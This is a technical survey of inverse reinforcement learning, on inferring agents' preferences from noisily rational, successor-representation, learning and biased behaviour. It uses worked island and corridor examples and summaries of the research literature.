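Pr(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b))

The sum runs over all actions b available in the state. The inverse temperature, β, sets how consistently the agent takes the action it values most. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the action it values most. Researchers call an agent that chooses this way noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

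An observer can't tell from choices alone how strong a preference is, because the formula contains only the product of β and the values. If an agent picks island A 85% of the time, that product must differ by about 1.73 between the islands. The difference in value is therefore 0.17 if β is 10 and 1.7 if β is 1. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues point out in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) that if the observer assumes a nearly perfect expert, arbitrarily small differences in reward can explain the expert's behaviour.

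### One choice, opposite conclusions

Suppose the islands agent used to take A2 and B2. Its liking for the boats then changes, and it next sails to island A. The observer knows that its liking for A1, A2, B1 and B2 is now one of two lists, and considers them equally likely beforehand:

- R1 = (0.675, 0.325, 0.85, 0.15)
- R2 = (0.85, 0.15, 0.675, 0.325)

With β = 10, a model-based agent with preferences R1 would value A at 0.675 and B at 0.85. It would pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(10 × 0.175)), or about 0.15. With R2 the two values swap, and it would pick A with probability 0.85. An observer who knows that the agent is model-based therefore gives R2 a probability of 0.85/(0.85 + 0.15) = 0.85.

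A successor agent's visit counts still reflect its old boat choices, so it values A at 0.325 and B at 0.15 under R1, and these values are swapped under R2. The same choice now gives R1 a probability of 0.85.

| Agent | Values under R1 | Values under R2 | Chance of picking A under R1 and R2 | Probability of R1 after the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | A 0.675, B 0.85 | A 0.85, B 0.675 | 0.15 and 0.85 | 0.15 |
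| Successor | A 0.325, B 0.15 | A 0.15, B 0.325 | 0.85 and 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Model-free | A 0.85, B 0.675 | A 0.85, B 0.675 | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0.5 |

A planner's choice of A is evidence that the best boat on A is better than the best boat on B. When the successor agent picks A, this is evidence only that A2 is better than B2. It gives no direct evidence about A1 or B1. The model-free agent's choice reflects old rewards, so the observer learns nothing from it about the new ones.

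Observing which boat the agent takes on arrival barely helps distinguish R1 from R2, because the agent would choose A1 over A2 with a probability of 97% under R1 and 99.9% under R2.

A strong prior can also outweigh a single choice. If the observer had started out 90% sure of R1, seeing a model-based agent choose A would lower that confidence only to 61%.

### When the learning rule stops mattering

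Suppose the agent keeps sailing to both islands and takes A1 and B1 when it gets there. Its visit counts gradually shift towards these boats. If p is the share of visits that M now assigns to the new boats, a successor agent with preferences R1 values A at 0.325 + 0.35p and B at 0.15 + 0.7p. With R2, the values of A and B swap.

At p = 0.5, both islands are worth 0.5 under either list, so the agent's choice is no longer evidence for either list. Above 0.5, picking A is evidence for R2, as it would be for a model-based agent. At p = 1, the successor agent calculates the same values as the model-based agent, so the observer draws the same conclusion from the same choice by either agent.

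This agreement depends on the agent reliably taking the best boat. Suppose it takes the better boat only 80% of the time, perhaps because the boats look alike. The boats on A are worth 1 and 0, and those on B are worth 0.85 each. Accurate visit counts give A a value of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so a successor agent picks B, which is worth 0.85. A model-based agent that expects to take the better boat values A at 1 and picks A. More experience won't remove this difference, because the successor agent's counts are already correct.

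The observer's conclusions differ too. Suppose the other possibility is that the boats worth 1 and 0 are on B and the two worth 0.85 are on A. The agent picks B, and β is again 10 for the choice of island. The observer gives a probability of 0.82 to the agent's favourite boat being on B if the agent is model-based, but 0.62 to it being on A if the agent is a successor agent.

A planner that took its own slips into account would also calculate 0.8 for A and pick B. The term "noisily rational" doesn't specify whether an agent does this. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, define such an agent's values as those of its own noisy policy, while Vuorio and colleagues use the values of the optimal policy.

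### Rewards that would make a policy optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell started from the stricter assumption that the agent makes no mistakes, and asked which reward functions would make its observed policy optimal.

To simplify the notation, we can rename the actions so that the observed action is called a* in every state. Let P* be its transition matrix and P_a the matrix for another action a. If rewards depend only on the state, the Bellman equation for the observed policy is V = R + γP*V, so

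V = (I − γP*)⁻¹ R

The agent gets the reward for its current state whatever it does, so its actions matter only through the next state. The observed policy is optimal if and only if no other action leads to a better next state on average. For every action a, this requires

P*V ≥ P_aV

in every state. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The matrix in the middle, (I − γP*)⁻¹, is the successor representation of the observed policy. Using Lehnert and Littman's relation, M_a = I + γP_aM, the condition simplifies to MR ≥ M_aR, which means that the visits that follow the observed action must be worth at least as much as those that follow any other action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) writes the condition with the transition matrix of the whole observed policy, so actions don't have to be renamed.

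For example, in the two-state world where an agent can stay or switch, with γ = 0.5, an agent that always stays in state 1 and always leaves state 2 has discounted visit counts of [2, 0] from state 1 and [1, 1] from state 2. The states are therefore worth 2r₁ and r₁ + r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are their rewards. The agent always chooses to go to state 1, so 2r₁ must be at least r₁ + r₂, and r₁ must be at least r₂. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this, but so do 100 and 99, or 0 and 0.

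An agent that always switches satisfies the condition only if both states have the same reward. An observer who rules out mistakes must therefore conclude that the agent is indifferent between the two states.

A reward of zero in every state fits every policy, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Ng and Russell therefore suggested choosing, among the rewards that fit the observed policy, the one that makes the observed action beat the next best by the largest margin. They also limited the size of the rewards and added a penalty that favours rewarding only a few states. These criteria can help the observer pick a plausible answer, but they are assumptions about preferences rather than evidence from behaviour.

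Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, tested this approach on a 16 by 16 grid where 10% of moves went in a random direction. They gave the method the complete optimal policy and the true transition probabilities. The inferred rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match in direction and random rewards score about 0. The optimal policy for the inferred rewards matched the original policy in 94% of states.

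Zhu and colleagues also considered animals that pursue one goal after another. Such an animal may move left at one spot while seeking water and right at the same spot while seeking food, so no single informative reward function makes all its moves optimal. The original method is then likely to infer a reward of zero everywhere. To avoid this, they split the record where the goal changes and infer separate rewards for each part.

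Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour isn't enough to identify the rewards. They show that if the agent also receives a bonus for varying its actions, an observer can identify the rewards up to a constant by watching the agent under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

### Successor features as a tool for the observer

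Ng and Russell's condition contains M even if the agent has never learned any visit counts, because the observer computes M from the agent's policy and the transitions. The condition therefore doesn't imply that the agent itself chooses by multiplying visit counts by rewards.

Successor features let an observer test many candidate weights w with little computation, just as they let an agent adjust to new rewards. But to check whether a planner's current policy is optimal, the observer needs features based on that policy's visits. If the observer uses visits from the old policy on the islands, it will interpret a planner's choice as if a successor agent had made it.

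Vuorio and colleagues used successor features in the Bayesian inference rule, with a bell-shaped prior over w and a softmax of ψ·w for the expert's choices. They wanted to help agents that know less than the expert they watch. In one example, one door hides gold, with a reward of 10, and another hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. The expert knows which door is which and always takes the gold. An agent that doesn't know and copies the expert opens each door half the time, for an average reward of −45, ignoring discounting. If the agent instead infers that the expert wants gold, it can first listen for the tiger, which has a reward of −1, and then open the right door for a total of 9, assuming that listening always reveals the right door.

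The expert never listens, so its behaviour provides no evidence about the penalty for listening. The agent has to get this from its prior, which is why Vuorio and colleagues specify the penalty for exploration separately.

*Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) addresses a different problem, that the observer may not know which features of the world matter to a demonstrator. Its method, BASIS, first trains on several tasks with known rewards in the same environment. It learns features φ that all the tasks share, successor features ψ, and separate weights w for each task.

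BASIS then learns from demonstrations of a new goal. It sets w to the average of the weights learned during practice, then adjusts w and ψ to make the demonstrator's actions more likely under a softmax of ψ·w. It also updates ψ along the demonstrated paths by temporal-difference learning, which keeps ψ consistent with the demonstrator's current behaviour. The inferred reward is φ(s,a)·w.

In a fruit-picking game, each practice task rewarded one colour of fruit, but the demonstrator collected 80% red and 20% orange. After 10,000 demonstrations, BASIS earned 25, well short of the demonstrator's 40. The three comparison methods did worse, and BASIS passed their final results with less than a third of the demonstrations. It also predicted the rewards better after 100 demonstrations than the other methods did after 1,000.

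In a driving simulation, the demonstrator preferred the left lane. BASIS stayed there 80% of the time, and the best comparison method 60%. Removing either the practice stage or the successor features made the results worse. However, someone has to design the practice tasks, and they have to be relevant. BASIS also cannot represent a demonstrator that relies on outdated visit counts, because it fits ψ to the demonstrator's current behaviour.

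### Matching visits without identifying preferences

An observer that only wants to reproduce behaviour may not need to know the preferences behind it. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, train a learner to encounter the same discounted totals of features as a demonstrator. Many earlier methods search for a reward that separates the two, train the learner to earn it, and repeat, which is slow and can be unstable. Jain and colleagues instead calculate the direction of the reward weights directly:

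w = ψ_demonstrator − ψ_learner

The learner changes its policy to earn more of φ(s)·w, and then recalculates the difference between the demonstrator's totals and its own. In the corridor, the demonstrator's totals for darkness and food are [1.9, 0.81]. A learner that stands still in the dark for two extra steps has totals of about [3.44, 0.66]. Subtracting these from the demonstrator's totals gives weights of −1.54 for darkness and 0.15 for food, so the learner earns more by hurrying.

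These weights show only that the learner spends too long in the dark, not that the demonstrator dislikes it. Once the totals match, both weights are zero and contain no information about preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), crediting Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, states more generally that matching feature totals is enough for imitation but doesn't uniquely identify the reward weights.

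The method works well for imitation. Jain and colleagues tested it on ten simulated control tasks, including running and walking. The learner saw a single demonstration of 1,000 steps, without the demonstrator's actions, and then practised for a million steps. Its average return, scaled to the demonstrator's, was 16% higher than that of competing methods, two of which did see the actions. The best features came from a network trained to predict the next state, so one-step prediction helped the learner match long-run visits. But the learner still has to find the demonstrated behaviour through its own exploration, and the method doesn't make that easier.

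*SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) treats the demonstrator's visits to states as a sign of what is valuable. The method learns the demonstrator's successor features from recorded behaviour and uses their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) as the reward for each state and action. It also creates slightly altered states and actions and lowers their rewards, to encourage a learner to stay near the demonstrated path.

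With one of the two training algorithms tested, agents using this reward scored 71 at stacking cubes, compared with 51 for agents that copied actions directly. At turning a tap, they scored 52 compared with 20. On a hammering task, they outscored agents trained on the true reward, 117 to 71. All these agents faced the same final test, so the substitute reward must have been easier to learn from, but this doesn't show that it matches what the demonstrator wanted.

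In the corridor, the row of M for s1 is [1, 0.9, 0.81], with length 1.57. The row for s3, where the agent gets its reward of 10, is [0, 0, 1], with length 1. If we used these lengths as rewards, the start of the corridor would get a higher reward than the end, because the agent has more visits ahead of it at the start. Such a method can help a learner stay on a good path, but it doesn't reliably show why the demonstrator took that path.

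### Agents that are still learning

So far the observer has mostly assumed that the agent's values or visit counts are fixed. But people often learn a task while others watch them, and Giles and Chan asked what an observer could infer from this. Their method keeps a simulated copy of the learner for each candidate reward function. After each attempt at the task, it calculates how likely each copy was to make the observed choices, and updates the candidates' probabilities. It then gives each copy the rewards its candidate assigns to what happened, and the copy learns from them.

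In the simplest example, action A usually leads to an apple and action B to a banana, but with probability ε the outcomes switch. The observer wants to know which fruit the demonstrator prefers. To add some numbers, suppose that the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, β is 2, and a learner starts with zero values and remembers the latest result of each action.

The learner's first choice is random. If it gets an apple and likes apples, it values that action at 1 and repeats the action with probability 0.88. If it prefers bananas, it repeats the action with probability 0.12. Seeing the learner repeat the action therefore raises the probability that it likes apples from 0.5 to 0.88, whatever the value of ε.

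If a noisily rational demonstrator already knows ε, its choices reveal less about its preference as ε approaches 0.5. At ε = 0.1, choosing A twice raises the probability that it likes apples to more than 0.99, so it reveals more than the learner does. At ε = 0.4, the same two choices raise that probability only to 0.83, and at ε = 0.5 they reveal nothing, because both actions are equally good. The learner still reveals its preference at ε = 0.5, because it reacts to the fruit it happened to get even though its action didn't affect its chances.

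Watching an agent learn can also reveal differences in reward that don't show in its behaviour once it has finished learning. In another test, Giles and Chan constructed four reward functions that make a noisily rational agent behave in exactly the same way, so no number of its demonstrations could distinguish them. One way to construct such functions is to add a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtract it, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. A learner reacts to individual rewards before it learns that they cancel, and at β = 5 the observer became virtually certain of the right function within 500 attempts.

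A learning agent doesn't always reveal more about its rewards than an experienced one. In a five-by-five grid with unreliable moves and 25 candidate reward functions, the learner revealed more than the noisily rational agent at β = 2 but less at β = 10. An experienced agent that rarely makes mistakes gives clear evidence about the best route. In small random environments, each attempt by the learner was less informative than one by the experienced agent, but 200 attempts by the learner were more informative than 200 by the experienced agent. The experienced agent kept repeating the same good route, while the learner reacted to many different experiences, including bad ones. When an observer treated the grid learner as experienced, the probability it assigned to the true rewards barely rose above the initial 4%.

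All of these learners were model-free and stored only action values, but the approach also works for a successor agent. It may take less computation, because when a successor agent learns from direct experience, its update to M depends on where it went and not on its rewards. The observer can therefore use one copy of M for all candidate reward functions if it knows the initial counts and the learning rate. For a model-free learner, the observer needs a separate table of values for each candidate.

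On the islands, tracking M in this way keeps the observer from becoming overconfident. After the successor agent's first trip to A, the observer gave R1 a probability of 0.85. Suppose the agent took A1 on that trip and learns with a step size of 0.5. Its row for A is now split equally between A1 and A2, so island A is worth 0.5 to it under both lists, while B is worth 0.15 under R1 and 0.325 under R2. The agent would probably choose A again under either list, so a second trip to A raises the probability of R1 only to about 0.86. An observer who ignored the learning would raise it to 0.97.

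Giles and Chan's method requires the observer to know the learning rule in detail. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues assume less in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). One version assumes only that the learner has no regret, meaning that its average shortfall compared with the best fixed policy shrinks to zero over time. In the other, the learner gradually becomes noisily rational. For each version, they prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the rewards and show that no guarantee is possible for others.

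## Inferring preferences when the learning rule is unknown or wrongly assumed

Suppose the observer of the islands agent thinks it is equally likely to be model-based or a successor agent relying on old visit counts. The agent's liking for boats A1, A2, B1 and B2 is again either R1 = (0.675, 0.325, 0.85, 0.15) or R2 = (0.85, 0.15, 0.675, 0.325), and it sails to A. A model-based agent would do this with probability 0.15 under R1 and 0.85 under R2, and a successor agent with probability 0.85 under R1 and 0.15 under R2. Averaged over the two types of agent, the probability is 0.5 under either list, so the observer remains as unsure about the agent's preferences as before.

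The table shows the probability of each combination after the choice.

| | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 0.075 | 0.425 |
| Successor | 0.425 | 0.075 |

The observer has learned that the agent probably has preferences R2 if it is model-based and R1 if it is a successor agent. Later evidence about the learning rule will therefore also be evidence about the preferences.

An observer who assumes the wrong learning rule is worse off. Suppose a successor agent with preferences R1 chooses A three times while its visit counts stay the same. An observer who is sure the agent is model-based will then be more than 99% confident in R2. Further choices of this kind will make the observer more confident in R2, even though the agent's preferences are R1.

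### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

The islands observer had to decide between only two learning rules. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who allows any rule. It treats behaviour as the output of two parts, a reward function and a decision procedure that turns rewards into a policy. The procedure includes all the agent's habits, biases and mistakes. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the agent's entire policy and its environment, so watching for longer can't help.

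When the learning rule is unknown, every reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, because for any reward function there is a procedure that ignores it and produces the same policy. For example, an agent that sails to A might want nothing and sail there regardless. It might want only to perform the actions it performs, and choose them greedily. Or it might hate everything it does and always choose the worst option. All three explanations predict the agent's behaviour perfectly.

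People usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. They argue that simplicity doesn't help here:

1. Given a procedure and a reward function, a short extra program yields the policy. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself.
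2. Each of the strange explanations above consists of the policy plus a short addition, so all of them are close to the minimum length.
3. Reversing the sign of the rewards and making the procedure minimise instead of maximise also takes only a short addition. A sensible explanation is therefore about as simple as one that gives the agent exactly the opposite preferences.
4. An explanation that people would find reasonable has to specify many details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It is therefore probably longer than the strange explanations.

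The first three steps require a programming language that can express these operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest. The fourth step is a conjecture, which they support by pointing to differences between cultures in judging rationality and to the long failure to find a simple theory of it. But the third step doesn't depend on the fourth, and it is a serious problem by itself because an assistant that can't distinguish a person's preferences from their opposite can't safely act on either.

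Armstrong and Mindermann offer a partial reply themselves. People constantly judge what others want and where they are going wrong, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions beyond simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They hope an observer with a few such assumptions could infer the rest from data.

The islands observer made two of these assumptions by considering only agents that care only about the boats and try to get more of what they like. Together, these assumptions exclude all the strange explanations, but they leave R1 and R2 exactly tied. In practice, an observer will find it harder to choose among sensible learning rules than to rule out absurd ones.

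The argument also covers only what an observer can learn from a policy. An engineer who can inspect an artificial agent's internals may be able to see whether it stores one-step transitions or long-run visit counts. With people, response times and answers to questions about what they expect to happen can provide some of this information.

### How much error a behavioural model tolerates

Even a sensible behavioural model will be somewhat wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which mistakes are harmless for three common models. A mistake is harmless by their weaker standard if the inferred rewards have the same optimal policies as the true ones, and by their stronger standard if both rank all policies in the same order.

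| Model the observer assumes | Errors it tolerates under the weaker standard | Errors it tolerates under the stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | None | None |
| The agent is noisily rational | Any, if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong inverse temperature β |
| The agent gets a bonus for varying its actions | No simple description | A wrong size for the bonus |

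These results help explain when an observer can safely treat a successor agent as noisily rational. With outdated counts and preferences R1, the agent sails to A most often, although B is better. This violates the condition in the table, so the observer may infer the wrong optimal policy. Once the agent's counts have shifted mostly to the new boats, it sails to B most often, and the mistaken assumption does no harm for these two lists of rewards.

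None of the three models is robust to an error in the transition probabilities or the discount factor, because rewards can cancel under the assumed values but not under the true ones. Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 90 for arriving at island B and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. At γ = 0.9 the discounted penalty is also 90, so the two cancel and don't affect behaviour, and an observer who assumes γ = 0.9 can't rule them out. If γ is really 0.89, the discounted penalty is 89. The remaining gain of 1 is more than any boat offers, so an assistant that planned with these inferred rewards would always sail to B.

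A small error about transitions can do the same. A gain of 100 and a loss of 100 cancel if they are equally likely, but if the true chances are 51% and 49%, the average is a gain of 2.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how bad these errors can be. Their distance between reward functions ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 when two functions rank all policies the same way, and at 0.5 the two are nearly unrelated. They proved that if the observer's γ or P is even slightly wrong, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed between the inferred and true reward functions. The theorem applies to almost any sensible behavioural model, because it requires only that adding rewards that cancel out leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. They also proved that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, a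 tiny error in the observed policy can have similarly large effects.

These are worst cases, and they rely on large rewards that almost cancel. An observer who knows that only the boats matter, and that each is worth between 0 and 1, would rule out a bonus of 90. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but they point out that the restricted set must then include the true rewards.

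### Worst cases and typical cases

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), contains a pessimistic theorem and a more hopeful one. The pessimistic theorem covers tasks with continuous actions. For any set of recorded actions, it is possible to construct an agent that behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts, but whose rewards the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. But the construction is contrived, because the agent's behaviour departs sharply from the model at exactly the recorded actions.

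The hopeful theorem assumes that the probability of each action changes in a regular way as rewards change. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. The average squared error in the inferred reward parameters is then at most

(2/c) × D

Here D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's true policy and the assumed one, over the states the agent visits, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Improving the behavioural model therefore lowers the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

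They also calculated how far false beliefs can move the policy. If ΔP is the largest total error in the agent's beliefs about the outcome of any action, |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward, then

D ≤ 2|A| R_max ΔP / (1 − γ)²

This limit is very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, a belief error of only 0.01 allows a divergence of 4. The successor and model-based agents make opposite choices of island, yet the divergence between their choices is only about 1.2.

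The experiments are more informative. In three small grids, an agent could walk past lava to a goal or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. It moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. An observer inferred the goal's value, assuming the agent had accurate beliefs and the correct discount factor. In one set of tests, the agent underestimated how often it would slip, and in another it discounted the future too heavily. In both, small differences between the true and assumed policies produced small errors in the inferred value, and the errors grew less than proportionally as those differences increased.

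Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft using its engines. The observer had to infer where the player was trying to land. The simulated players either misjudged the engines' power or hadn't finished learning. The researchers also recorded ten people playing a simplified version and trained a network to imitate them. The observer inferred the landing place more accurately the closer its model came to this imitation.

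Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the squared distance between rewards. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are very close by this measure but lead to opposite choices. Skalse and Abate also object to the assumption that only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false.

Both sets of results can be right. In these experiments, the observer had to estimate only one number, the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, so the unknown reward couldn't include bonuses and penalties that cancel out. The theorems by Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function. A slightly wrong model may therefore be good enough when the observer already knows what kinds of things the agent cares about. But confusing an agent that has an outdated successor representation with a model-based one is more than a slight error, because it reverses the predicted choice.

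### Outdated visit counts as false beliefs

An observer can describe an agent with an outdated successor representation as a planner with false beliefs. This lets the observer use existing methods, and in some cases the description is exact.

On the islands, the transitions haven't changed. The successor agent values each island by the boats it used to take there, so it calculates

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Σₐ′ π_old(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)

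A planner would evaluate its actions this way if it knew the transitions but expected to keep following its old policy, π_old. Its only mistake is about its own future choices. It expects to take A2, but when it arrives and compares the boats, it takes A1.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled a similar mistake. Their agents multiply the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how impatient they are. With k = 1 and one-day steps, an agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. It may therefore plan to wait for the $110, then change its mind when the $100 becomes available. A naive agent doesn't foresee this change, while a sophisticated one does and avoids the temptation. An observer could adapt their method to a successor agent just by replacing the future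 choices that the naive agent expects with those of the old policy.

A change in transitions is harder to describe this way. In the crossed-paths example, state 3 used to lead to state 5, with a reward of 10, and now leads to state 6, with a reward of 1. State 2 is now the better starting choice. The successor agent still chooses state 1, as a planner using the old transitions would. But it has corrected its row for state 3, so its predictions don't all fit a single false map of the environment.

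To see the difference, suppose that state 3 also has an exit worth 5, which the agent ignored while state 5 lay ahead. The agents would then behave as follows after the change:

| Agent | Choice at the start | Choice in state 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with accurate beliefs | State 2 | Does not go there |
| Planner that believes 3 still leads to 5 | State 1 | Continues, expecting the reward of 10 |
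| Successor agent with a corrected row for state 3 | State 1 | Takes the exit |

An observer who sees only the starting choice can treat the successor agent as a planner with a false belief. To predict the whole journey, the observer needs a model in which the agent's predictions about a link depend on where the agent is.

The two also learn differently. A planner corrects its choice at the start as soon as it is told that state 3 now leads to state 6, but a successor agent that learns only from its own steps doesn't change its row for state 1 when given the same information.

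### Inferring beliefs as well as rewards

Evans and colleagues inferred the agent's preferences, beliefs and type together. They gave each combination a prior probability, then updated it by Bayes' rule after observing the agent's route through a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and several branches of a doughnut chain.

In one test, the agent ended up at a doughnut shop on two trips and at the café on one. The method still gave a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the café, because temptation could explain the two visits to the doughnut shop. A model that didn't account for impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the trip to the café as a random error.

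Some routes remained ambiguous. An agent that took a long route to the café might have been avoiding temptation, or heading for the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The method can represent this uncertainty, but only for the types of agent that researchers have included in the model.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) inferred an agent's beliefs and rewards separately. They first watched the agent perform tasks with known rewards and inferred what it believed about the effects of its actions. To do this, they assumed that it planned almost optimally given its beliefs and searched for the transition probabilities that made its actions most likely. They then used the inferred beliefs to infer its rewards in other tasks.

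The known tasks need to have different goals. If they all had the same goal, the observer could explain any behaviour by supposing that the agent believes every action leads straight to it.

Reddy and colleagues simulated an agent with false beliefs in a grid. An observer who assumed the agent's beliefs were accurate failed to learn its rewards, while an observer who used the inferred beliefs succeeded. An observer who estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than Reddy and colleagues' method, a result they relate to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

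They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. An assistant then replaced each player's action with the one that would have the effect the player expected. Players landed successfully more often, and their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This shows the inferred beliefs were useful, but Reddy and colleagues tested the inference of unknown rewards only in simulation.

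The method assumes that beliefs stay fixed. This is reasonable for a player who has practised but still finds the controls awkward. It would be a poor assumption for a successor agent, whose visit counts change with each trip and may imply different things about the same link.

### Agents with two systems

People may combine a planner with something more automatic, and the two may want different things. In Peysakhovich (2019), *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, system 1 is fast and impatient and system 2 is deliberate. System 2 makes the choices, but it pays a cost for overruling system 1:

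system 2's reward − ψ × (what system 1 gives up)

For example, if system 1 values a doughnut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while system 2 values them at −1 and 1, the doughnut's total is −1 and the smoothie's is 1 − ψ. The person therefore eats the smoothie if ψ is at most 2. System 1 also discounts the future more heavily. If its discount factor is 0.6 and system 2's is 0.99, the person would commit today to eating the smoothie tomorrow if ψ is at most 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 would therefore eat the doughnut today but choose the smoothie for tomorrow.

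Peysakhovich then placed both snacks in a small grid and set ψ to 5. Agents that started next to the doughnut ate it, while agents that started further away walked around it to reach the smoothie. A standard method that assumed a single rational planner inferred that the agents liked doughnuts, even with plenty of data and the true discount factors. A system that used this result to choose between offering a doughnut and offering nothing would offer the doughnut, which would make the agent worse off by system 2's standard.

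Methods with the correct two-system model found that only system 1 liked doughnuts. The results also depended on whether the model assumed that system 1 foresees system 2 overruling it later. Assuming this foresight gave the right order of preferences even for agents whose system 1 lacked it, but assuming no foresight gave the wrong order for agents whose system 1 had it.

This approach requires someone to decide that system 2's rewards are the person's true preferences, which behaviour can't settle. Both systems plan with a full model of the environment and never learn. Peysakhovich suggests that a more realistic system 1 would be model-free, so part of the conflict between the systems might come from outdated values rather than different desires.

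### Learning the decision procedure from data

If no one knows which biases an agent has, a neural network might learn them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the agent's policy from a map and a reward function. They then inferred the agent's rewards by adjusting the reward function until the network's output matched what the agent did.

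They avoided the impossibility argument by assuming that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments and adding one of two further assumptions. In one version, the observer knew the rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks and learned how the agent plans from those. In the other, the observer knew none of the rewards but assumed that the agent was close to optimal, so the network began as an optimal planner and then adapted.

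The tests used 14 by 14 grids and 12 simulated agents. Six agents never made random errors. One of these was optimal, and the others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious about slipping. The other six were the same agents with random errors added. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that an optimal planner earned using the inferred rewards, averaged over each group from the paper's results.

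| Observer's approach | Agents without noise | Noisy agents |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal agent | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes a noisily rational agent | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns the procedure from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts as an optimal planner and adapts | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planning calculation that assumes a near-optimal agent | 96% | 48% |

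Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the procedure helps, but that the inaccuracy of neural-network planners outweighs the benefit. This is true for agents without noise, where the exact calculation did better despite its wrong assumptions. For noisy agents, the exact calculation did far worse than either learned procedure. Whether learning was worthwhile therefore depended more on the agents' random errors than on their systematic biases. The biases were mostly harmless in these grids because an agent that reaches the best square reveals which square is best.

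When no rewards were known, the method had to start by assuming that the agent was near-optimal. Without that assumption, it earned only 3% of the maximum reward. Nothing then tied the agent's behaviour to the pursuit of its rewards, so the network could fit that behaviour equally well with useless rewards.

A successor agent would violate the assumption that the same map and rewards always lead to the same policy. On the islands, its choice also depends on which boats it used to take. To learn its procedure, the network would also need the agent's history as input.

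### How people judge habits

People solve a version of this problem every day when they predict what someone else will do. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, 2016) tested whether people allow for habits in these predictions. In the first experiment, 264 participants watched a person commute along the shortest available route on a map, either twice or eight times. A new shortcut then opened. Of the participants who had seen two trips, 94% predicted that the person would take the shortcut, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight.

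The difference was in the right direction but small. In an earlier study of a virtual maze, most people overlooked half of the shortcuts after nine repetitions, so the participants here probably expected the commuter to plan too much. When the participants learned that the commuter had kept to the old route, 43% of those who had seen two trips and 57% of those who had seen eight mentioned habit or routine in their explanations.

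Someone who sees a commuter take a route eight times might also conclude that the commuter likes it, which is an inference about rewards rather than habits. In a second experiment, Gershman and colleagues therefore told 51 participants that the commuter might form a habit and asked how likely this was to stop the commuter from using the shortcut. Participants put the chance of staying on the old route at about 0.3 after five days. Their estimates rose with repetition but levelled off near 0.5, even after 100 days.

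Later experiments used short stories to vary how consistent a character's past actions were, how quickly the character decided and how much else was on the character's mind. Fast decisions and a high mental load should favour habits. The experiments also measured how much blame participants thought a harmful action deserved. People might blame habitual actions less because habits seem harder to control, or just as much because punishment can change habits. Gershman and colleagues expected less blame. They conclude overall that people's judgements are sensitive to the conditions that favour habits.

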